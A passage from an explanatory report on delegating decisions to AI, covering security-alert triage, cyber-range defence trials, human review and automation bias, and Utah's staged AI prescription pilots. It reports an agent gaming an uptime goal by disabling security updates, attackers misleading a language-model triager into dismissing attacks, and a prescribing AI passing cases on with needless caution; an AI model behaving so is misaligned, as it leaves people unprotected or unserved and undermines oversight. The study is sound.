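A second check on each alarm also helps, though less than its accuracy might suggest. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services tested their own AI agent for investigating security alerts. It recognised 97.1% of real attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms across 794 cases drawn from 129 patterns of past incidents.

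If the agent did equally well on the 10,099 alarms above, it would confirm 96 of the 99 real ones and about 2,660 of the false ones, so only 3.5% of the confirmed alarms would be real. The benchmark scores are good, but they don't include the base rate, so we can't use them to tell how often an automatic response would target a machine because of a false alarm.

### The threshold for acting on an alarm

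An alarm that is probably false may still justify action if an intrusion would cost much more than an interruption. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, F the cost of acting on a false alarm, and M the cost of missing a real attack:

1. Acting costs (1 − p) × F on average.
2. Doing nothing costs p × M on average.
3. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × F < p × M.
4. Rearranging gives *p > F / (F + M)*.

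The threshold for acting on an alarm is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed intrusion. If isolating a machine needlessly costs $10,000 and an intrusion costs $1 million, the threshold is 10,000/1,010,000, or 0.99%. Only 0.98% of the detector's alarms are real, which is just below the threshold. Over 10 million events, acting on every alarm would cause about $100 million in needless interruptions and prevent $99 million in intrusion losses.

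If the AI acted only on alarms that the second check confirmed, it would prevent $96 million in intrusion losses, while needless interruptions would cost about $27 million. More than 96% of the machines it isolated would not have been compromised. Automatic action can therefore be worthwhile even when most alarms are false.

The threshold depends on the machine. If isolating a hospital server could do $1 million of harm, the AI should be more than 50% sure before it acts. A threshold of 0.01% is enough for a spare laptop whose absence costs $100. An owner who sets one threshold for every machine will probably leave laptops exposed or cut off servers too readily.

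The formula also assumes that the whole $1 million is lost if the AI doesn't act. If an analyst would look at the alarm soon enough to prevent half of the loss, automatic action saves only the other half, and the threshold rises to about 2%. The comparative rule for delegation applies here because the alternative to an AI is rarely to do nothing.

Decisions may do more harm together than they would separately. Isolating 500 machines at once can stop an entire organisation, which could be far worse than 500 separate interruptions. An opponent who can set off false alarms could even use the defence to cause the outage. Limiting how many machines the AI may isolate before a person reviews the situation would reduce that danger, but it would also slow the response to an attack that really is spreading.

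### Trials of automated defence

The most informative trial put automated defenders on a realistic network and penalized them for the disruption they caused. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which used a *cyber range*, a closed network for security exercises, run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The network had 37 virtual machines and simulated staff who sent emails and opened files. Automated attack software tried to take over machines in 134 two-hour runs.

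A defender could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network. It lost points while the attacker controlled a machine and while its own actions kept one out of service, and it lost more for important machines. The researchers compared a simple rule that acted on every alert with two AIs that had learned by trial and error in a simulator, one of them from alerts with 1% errors added. They also ran the attacks with no defence and gave the same task to five people experienced in analysing security logs.

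The attacker either roamed widely or took a narrow path to one target. With simulated staff present, the average costs were:

| Defender | Wide attack: damage | Wide attack: cost of defence | Wide attack: total | Narrow attack: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Simple rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| AI | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| AI trained with errors | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 5,812 |
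| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,956 |

The first AI limited the damage from the wide attack about as well as people did, but its own actions cost almost 12 times as much. It did more harm than the attacker would have done unopposed. Training with errors made the other AI more cautious. That AI was the only automated defender that did better than no defence, and only against the wide attack. Against the narrow attack, every automated defender did worse than no defence, and people did no better than no defence.

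Much of the cost came from ordinary activity by the simulated staff. In the narrow attack, the more cautious AI's total cost was 80% higher with the staff present than without them.

Nyberg and colleagues conclude that their approach is still far from practical, mainly because it is sensitive to false alerts. The human result comes from only two people in the wide attack and three in the narrow one, and the ranking depends on the points assigned to each machine. The attack software followed one of two preset strategies, so the trial doesn't show how the defenders would do against an attacker who had studied them.

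Canale's simulation did include an attacker, who tried to mislead the language model reviewing the alerts. The model could close alerts it judged harmless, which is also a delegated decision because no analyst sees a closed alert. It removed 90% of the false alarms it reviewed, but it also dismissed 31–44% of the attacks. Misleading information from the attacker made it dismiss more attacks.

The model did much better once a fixed policy limited its authority. The policy sent the highest-risk alerts to analysts and let the model close others only when it was very confident. The whole system kept 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it. By the rule of three, 25 correct decisions are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 12%, and the model dismissed four attacks in three new simulations. The system found only 17% of attacks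 of the types that Canale had kept out of the tuning, which is the most worrying figure for a security decision because opponents can try new kinds of attack.

*PocketAgents* (2026) tests a similar limit on AI that blocks attacks. A language model investigates, but separate software accepts its decision only as a report in a fixed format. In 18 trials, the software accepted 13 blocks and rejected four badly formed reports, and in the remaining trial the agent correctly took no action. A format check can stop a garbled command, but not a well-formed report that names the wrong machine. Even 18 perfect trials would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 15%.

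None of these trials measures how often a defence fails in a real organisation. Microsoft's account of the attack on QNET reports a field result, but a single success can't show how often Defender isolates the wrong computer.

### Fast attacks and hurried repairs

The best argument for delegation is speed. If an attack spreads in minutes, an analyst who takes half an hour to read an alert can only help clean up. The people in the Swedish trial did well partly because the attack needed about two hours to reach its goals, which gave them time to think. A much faster attack might have reversed the ranking.

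Software repairs are under similar pressure. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) quotes the former *New York Times* reporter Nicole Perlroth as saying that the first attack on a flaw comes, on average, seven days before the patch is released. If that is right, installing patches instantly would shorten the danger but often not prevent the first attacks, and organisations would still need a way to contain intruders.

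Hurried repairs can also do the damage themselves. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, describe a series of failures in November 2026:

| Date | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft email and workplace tools worldwide | A failure during a server upgrade, traced to a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
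| November 13 | US flights, grounded for more than four hours | A malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network |
| November 16 | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| November 17 | Apple's App Store and music service | An internal update |
| November 17 | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance, which the intelligence chief linked to security patches |

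The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said its own did not stem from AI or agents. The clearest link to AI is at the NSA. In October, AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations rushed to fix them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including some at the NSA, did "not come back up" after this patching.

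The evidence about the banks is weaker. McAfee cites a *Washington Sun* report, based on three anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that AI-driven patching caused the outages.

Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026) reports that Clayton later said Americans should expect more outages as organisations modernise old systems, but that the upgrades were necessary. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a similar warning from former security officials about rushed repairs.

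None of these accounts attributes the failure to an AI that installed a patch without approval, but they matter for delegating that decision because they show that a change meant to protect or improve a system can disable it. Choosing whether to patch now or test first is the same kind of decision as choosing whether to isolate a machine. Suppose a patch has a one-in-200 chance of causing a $1 million outage, and a day of testing would catch four out of five such faults. Testing then saves $4,000 on average. If an intrusion would also cost $1 million, waiting is worthwhile only when the chance of an intrusion during that day is below 0.4%.

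Testing is less useful when faults take a long time to appear. Microsoft began installing its network fix in the summer, months before the defect brought down its services. An AI that tested a patch for a day and then monitored it for a week without seeing problems could have approved the same fix.

Automatic isolation can go wrong in the same way when the AI doesn't know about planned work. *SecODD* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which an agent sees files changing in bulk on an important server, mistakes this for an attack and cuts the server off. The changes come from an approved data transfer, and customers lose a service. The paper proposes requiring two independent signs of an attack before isolation, reducing the agent's authority when it has no record of planned changes, and suspending that authority after repeated false alarms on the same kind of machine. Two alarms that both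 respond to changing files wouldn't count as independent signs, since the transfer could easily set off both.

### What national cyber agencies advise

On May 1, 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), deals mainly with agents built on language models. The agencies advise organisations to use such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

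Their more detailed advice would apply to an agent that defends a network:

- Give the agent only the permissions its task requires, and don't let it change them.
- Require a person's approval for high-stakes actions.
- Make the agent stop and ask when it is uncertain.
- Keep records of its actions where it can't alter them.
- Prepare a way to undo its changes and return to an earlier version.
- Test it against realistic opponents, and repeat the tests as its tools and surroundings change.

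The agencies also warn that an agent may meet its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to maximize a system's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. An evaluator who measured only uptime would record this as a success.

The limit to low-risk tasks, read strictly, rules out letting a language-model agent isolate a hospital server on its own. It might allow the agent to isolate an ordinary laptop, where the interruption does little harm and staff can quickly reverse it. The guidance doesn't settle such cases, and it gives no failure rate that would make an agent fit for riskier work. That caution is reasonable given how damaging false alarms were in the Swedish trial, but it can also do harm if attackers move faster than the people who have to approve a response.

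For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so an opponent who could mislead one of them might well mislead the others too.

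## How much human supervision adds

The national cyber agencies want a person to approve an AI agent's high-stakes actions. The added safety depends on how well that person checks the actions, so an evaluator should treat the supervisor as another component with its own error rates.

Suppose an AI makes the wrong decision in 5% of cases, and a reviewer checks every decision before it takes effect. In 1,000 cases:

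1. The AI makes 50 errors.
2. The reviewer catches 60% of them, or 30, which leaves 20. If the reviewer changed nothing else, the error rate would fall to 2%.
3. The reviewer also wrongly overturns 3% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds about 28 new errors.
4. The total is about 49 errors, or 4.9%, almost the same as with no reviewer.

In general, if e is the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches (the *catch rate*) and w the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns, then:

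*error rate with review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w*

The same reviewer can help a poor AI and harm a good one:

| AI's error rate | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| 5% | 2% | 2.9% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

These totals count all errors equally, which can make review look worse than it is. Suppose the AI renews prescriptions, all its errors are wrong renewals, and each wrong renewal does 20 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. In the 5% case, the reviewer would then cut total harm by 57%, even though the number of errors barely changes.

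Overturning a correct decision can also be the worse mistake. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected that identification.

### Approval, veto and later review

A supervisor can approve each decision in advance ("in the loop"), monitor the AI and step in when something looks wrong ("on the loop"), or review its overall performance afterwards ("over the loop"). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives these as the usual names.

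The first two differ in what happens when the supervisor does nothing. The Patriot, a US air-defence missile system, can work either way. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years.

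Suppose a supervisor fails to respond in time on one decision in ten. If the AI needs approval, it does nothing in those cases, which is tolerable for a prescription renewal but not for a plant's emergency shutdown. If the supervisor only has a veto, the AI acts in all of them, including those where it is wrong. An owner should therefore require approval when a wrong action is worse than a late one, and rely on a veto when delay is worse.

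Reviewing decisions afterward can uncover a recurring fault, though it can't prevent the first harm. Suppose a reviewer samples 5% of decisions and catches 60% of the errors in the sample. Each error then has a 3% chance of being caught. On average, the reviewer finds the fault at its 33rd error, and has a 95% chance of finding it within about 100 errors. This delay matters for plans such as Utah's, which would move from having physicians approve each prescription renewal to reviewing a monthly sample.

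### Why reviewers miss errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two mistakes this causes, overlooking a problem the machine didn't flag and acting on its incorrect advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a way to isolate the second mistake. Researchers record a person's own answer first, then count how often wrong advice changes a right answer to a wrong one.

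Wrong AI suggestions can make human reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

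Reviewing an AI's draft can go just as badly. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians checked 18 AI-written replies to patients. Four replies contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of these, and only one physician addressed all four, yet 90% called the drafts trustworthy. Epocrates adds that 35–45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. If reviewers caught only one-third of errors, 33 of the 50 errors in the first example would get through, instead of 20.

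Training doesn't remove people's tendency to trust incorrect AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

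Part of this gap may exist because the other group received good advice, so the gap doesn't measure how much worse wrong advice is than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that compared the two. Correct advice made a correct decision far more likely, but incorrect advice made people less accurate than they were with no advice.

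Several working conditions can lower the catch rate further:

- **Rare errors.** If an AI errs once in 10,000 decisions and a reviewer checks 100 a day, the reviewer meets one error in 100 working days. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.
- **High volume and little time.** In simulations described in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI's draft of a medical note. At that speed, one person could check about 107 notes in eight hours without a break. A person who had to check 500 would have less than a minute for each. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes, however, that studies disagree on whether time pressure itself increases automation bias.
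- **Difficult checks.** The harder it is to verify an answer independently, the more people defer to the machine. Explanations from the AI don't reliably help, and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer.
- **Missing information.** A reviewer who sees only the AI's report has little chance of noticing what it left out. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that a clinician is unlikely to recover a finding that the AI omitted.

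The first condition is a reason to doubt that these experiments show how well reviewers will do at work. The AI was wrong in 22–50% of the test cases, far more often than an owner would accept. Reviewers who rarely see an error could easily do worse.

Other evidence is more favourable to supervisors. *For the record* cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors were common, and a clinician who was at the appointment knows what the note should contain. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while all four used experts doing work that matched their jobs.

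*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics. Some doctors received a chatbot's reports, and the researchers could not distinguish their notes from those of doctors who received none. This is good evidence that these doctors weren't copying the reports, but it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors they would catch.

The right help may also raise the catch rate. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with an interval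 from 1.4 to 13.9. The benefit could be smaller in practice, because other models may easily spot planted errors but share ChatGPT's own mistakes.

Outside medicine, Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young adults from nine countries who had attended university. Participants classified an aircraft as friendly or hostile in seconds, received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. When the AI was wrong and the correct answer was visible, the cadets switched to the AI's answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the other group.

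The researchers suggest that military education and experience with AI help, but they can't separate their effects from those of other differences between the groups. The cadets did better in practice rounds, with 77% correct against 52% for the other participants, and took the survey three years later. Everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. That is a sensible precaution for real reviewers too, although it takes time.

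### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. On the night of March 22, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) says the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They checked for the signal that identifies friendly aircraft, received none and fired.

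The Patriot crew had little they could use to correct the computer. The Tornado's identification equipment had almost certainly failed, and the battery lacked the codes for a second identification signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider airspace. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

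Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that a Patriot in automatic mode could not fire until a person had taken a second look. On April 2, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. According to Hawley, the officer either didn't know or didn't remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which readying a launcher meant firing it. There was no target at the false track, and the missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

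*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) calculates that two of the Patriots' 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The other nine were against real ballistic missiles. This is another case of false alarms dominating when real threats are rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 friendly flights, compared with those nine missiles, so one fatal mistake in roughly 20,000 flights was enough to produce the 18%.

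The board recommended giving operators more control. After the second shootdown, the Air Force went further and let Patriots fire only with its specific permission. Patriots caused no more friendly-fire deaths in that campaign, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to get permission. The rule effectively stopped the Patriots from defending anyone, and it did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles at them.

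### When people and AI do worse together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Adding the AI improved on people's results by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but adding people worsened the AI's results by 0.54 when the AI was better.

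Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, has no sound basis for overruling the AI.

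The AI systems in these experiments are now several generations old, so the averages are weak evidence about current combinations of people and AI. The pattern may still hold, in which case giving a human the final say will lower accuracy in more tasks as AI improves. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians that had a similar result. Physicians with a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without one scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. But in the Swedish cyber trial, people did far better than the automated defenders against the wide attack, so a human veto would probably have helped.

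The pooled results measure average performance, so they don't show how often a reviewer adds trivial errors but prevents a deadly one.

### A safeguard or a formality

Those who consider supervision necessary argue that machines fail in situations their designers didn't foresee, when a person may understand the context better. In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) calls for militaries to require human verification of lethal actions, especially where civilians are likely to die. Hawley agrees that computers handle ambiguous situations badly and that resolving them falls to operators, but only "if they have the time and expertise to do so".

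Hawley's experience also supports the opposite view. US policy had long required "positive human control" of such weapons without clearly defining it, and Hawley writes that officials accepted little more than "a warm body" at the controls. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

If supervision is a formality, its main effect may be to give an organisation someone to blame. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. After the Patriot crew shot down the Tornado, however, investigators found no negligence and nobody faced discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004).

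*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two conditions for meaningful control. The system has to respond to the supervisor's reasons, and its behaviour has to be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. The officer who ordered the launchers made ready had the authority to prevent the shot but misunderstood what the order would do, so the second condition wasn't met.

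If nobody has measured how many errors human supervisors can catch, the objection that supervision is a formality is convincing. But it isn't a good reason to remove supervisors who have the time, information and authority to disagree with the system. If supervisors catch only a third of errors at the workload their employer sets, the employer should be held responsible for the errors they miss.

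### Testing the supervisor and the AI together

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that itself needs testing. One way to do this is to put known errors into the reviewer's ordinary work:

1. Collect decisions for which independent experts have established the right answer.
2. Change some of them to contain the kinds of errors the AI makes, including omissions.
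3. Mix these with correct decisions in the normal queue, at the normal pace, and block every test decision from taking effect.
4. Count the errors that reviewers catch and the correct decisions they overturn.
5. Compare the results with those of the AI alone and the reviewers alone on the same cases.

If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for their catch rate is about 50% to 70%. Planting 100 errors at a rate of one per 100 decisions takes 10,000 decisions. Planting one in every two decisions would take only 200, but reviewers who see so many errors will probably look harder than usual. Knowing the queue always contains some planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. If so, the owner should keep planting errors after the evaluation ends, or the measured catch rate may no longer apply.

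The planted errors also help estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and find 30 real errors in 1,000 decisions. The AI probably made about 50 errors, so reviewers missed about 20. This assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to spot. If reviewers catch only 40% of the real errors, the AI made about 75 and reviewers missed about 45.

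A human veto has to be tested in real time, because a correct objection that comes too late doesn't prevent the action. The Defense Science Board recommended training Patriot crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", and evaluators could use the same scenarios to count how many wrong shots a crew stops before launch. The crews still need such tests. Hawley wrote in 2017 that mistakes like those of 2003 kept occurring in trials of upgraded Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

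*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance once a system is in use. The reviewer in the first example would be expected to overturn about 5.9% of decisions, rightly or wrongly, so only about one in 400 runs of 100 decisions would be approved in full. An owner who sees many such runs should suspect that the reviewer has stopped checking or that the AI now makes far fewer errors, and could find out which by planting errors again.

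## Extending authority in stages: AI prescribing in Utah

Having a person review every decision is expensive, so an owner who comes to trust an AI will want less review. Under *staged delegation*, the AI gains authority step by step as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with two AIs that prescribe medicines. State officials waived the legal requirements that would have prevented it, and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The state therefore decides largely on its own how fast each AI gains authority.

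### The two schedules

Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions from a list of 192 drugs. Nolla Health's AI, whose pilot began on October 5, 2026, issues new prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review for Nolla. They resemble the stages in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic:

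| What physicians do | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each prescription in advance | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Review a sample | 5–10% a month | A weekly sample |

Both agreements expire after 12 months. Doctronic may ask for one extension of up to a year.

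For Doctronic's first stage, the signed agreement requires advance review for the first 250 patients in total, whatever drugs they take. Two published accounts differ from the agreement. Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*, reports that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* also gives 250 per drug class.

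The difference matters most for the riskier drugs. The list has nine classes, so reviewing 250 renewals per class would mean 2,250 reviews. Only five of the 192 drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots. If patients requested every drug equally often, about seven of the first 250 renewals would be for one of these five. If the AI decided all seven correctly, reviewers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it gets fewer than 35% of such cases wrong. A separate count for each class would be a better rule than the one Utah adopted.

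Counting patients rather than renewals does have one advantage, because three renewals for the same patient rely on much the same medical history and so provide less evidence than renewals for three different people.

### The first five months

Doctronic's first results cover five months in which a physician had to approve every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results as percentages and describes the sample as small. Scaled to 1,000 requests, they look like this:

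| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Neither physician approved without more information | 22 |
| **AI passed the case to a physician** | **280** |
| Physician agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| Physician found it overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because a second physician looked at a recommendation only if the first had doubts. No second physician reviewed the 655 renewals that the first approved.

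Suppose two physicians each approve 91% of recommendations, independently of each other. Then 99% of the recommendations will get at least one approval, but only 83% will get both. In Utah the second physicians approved about two-thirds of the disputed cases, well below 91%, which suggests that many of the first physicians' doubts were reasonable.

The 22 cases that neither physician approved are not necessarily dangerous errors, since the first reviewers wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget. The small sample also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If it had consisted of 250 requests, neither physician would have approved about five of 180 recommendations, a rate with a 95% interval of about 1% to 6%.

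When the AI declined to recommend a renewal, the patient got a telehealth appointment, according to the state data sheet quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026). Officials wrote in the data sheet that they welcomed overcaution in a new system and weren't rushing to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more.

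Tuning would weaken the evidence from the first stage. An AI adjusted to approve the 87 overly cautious cases might also approve some of the 193 that it was right to pass on. The 97% figure describes the cautious version, so physicians would again need to review the new version's decisions in advance.

### When doctors are the standard

The pilot measures the AI against physicians, but physicians also make mistakes and disagree with one another. Suppose every request has one right answer, the AI finds it with probability a, a physician finds it with probability r, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

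*agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)*

Very different pairs can produce 91% agreement:

| AI is right | Physician is right | They agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91% | 91% |
| 95.3% | 95.3% | 91% |
| 91% | 100% | 91% |

The score measures agreement with a reviewer, so an AI that was always right would lose points whenever the reviewer was wrong. An AI that copied all the reviewer's mistakes would score 100%, even though it was right only 91% of the time.

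The AI and the physicians reviewing it may have made the same mistakes. The reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, the physician may have approved the renewal for the same reason the AI recommended it. Automation bias could also have raised agreement if reviewers saw the AI's recommendation before making up their own minds.

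A fairer comparison is with the rate at which physicians agree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging, but an AI could disagree with physicians no more often than they disagree with each other, and its disagreements could still be much more serious. Two physicians might differ in nine cases out of 100, always about whether to wait for a routine test. The AI might also differ from them in nine, but in one of these it renews a blood thinner for a patient who is bleeding.

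Ordinary disagreement can also hide rare errors. If physicians normally disagree in 9% of cases and the AI adds a dangerous error in 1 of every 1,000 cases, the disagreement rate rises to 9.1%. Evaluators would need about 640,000 cases for an 80% chance of detecting that increase from the rate alone. They can find such errors much sooner by examining each disagreement and grading the harm it could have caused.

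Doctronic grades its disagreements on a published scale. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that the ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The grades would be more convincing if outside physicians assigned them without knowing which decision came from the AI. Later laboratory results and hospital admissions would provide a check independent of anyone's opinion of the original decision.

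### What the stage sizes can rule out

The Office also reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. By the rule of three, a stage of n patients without serious harm supports an upper limit of about 3/n. Doctronic's founders told Nolan that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year, so the last column applies each limit to 20,000 patients:

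| Patients without serious harm | Highest rate not ruled out | Serious harms at that rate among 20,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% | 600 |
| 250 (Doctronic's first stage) | 1.2% | 240 |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% | 120 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two stages) | 0.24% | 48 |

These are upper limits, and the true rates could be far lower. But few people would knowingly accept 48 serious injuries from routine renewals. To rule out a serious injury rate above one in 10,000, or two in 20,000, the state would need about 30,000 patients without a serious injury. An AI that seriously injured one in 1,000 patients, ten times that rate, would have a 78% chance of getting through the first 250 without a serious injury and a 29% chance of getting through all 1,250.

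The first stage is even less informative about harm than the table suggests, because physicians can stop a wrong renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. A record without harm therefore reflects the combined performance of the AI and its reviewers. Evaluators should instead count the renewals that *would* have caused serious harm if nobody had checked them. Harm can occur in the second stage, but a renewal lasts up to 90 days, so evaluators should allow time for problems to appear before deciding whether to move on.

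A wrong skin cream will usually do less damage than a wrong blood thinner, which helps to justify Nolla's smaller stages. But Nolla's AI has to decide what condition the patient has, while Doctronic's starts from a clinician's earlier prescription.

Refusing or delaying treatment also does harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking medicines as prescribed. If the AI prevented enough missed doses, it could be worth using even at a harm rate above one in 10,000. However, the Office said at three months that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later stages.

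### Objections and the state's replies

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and that without that review, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

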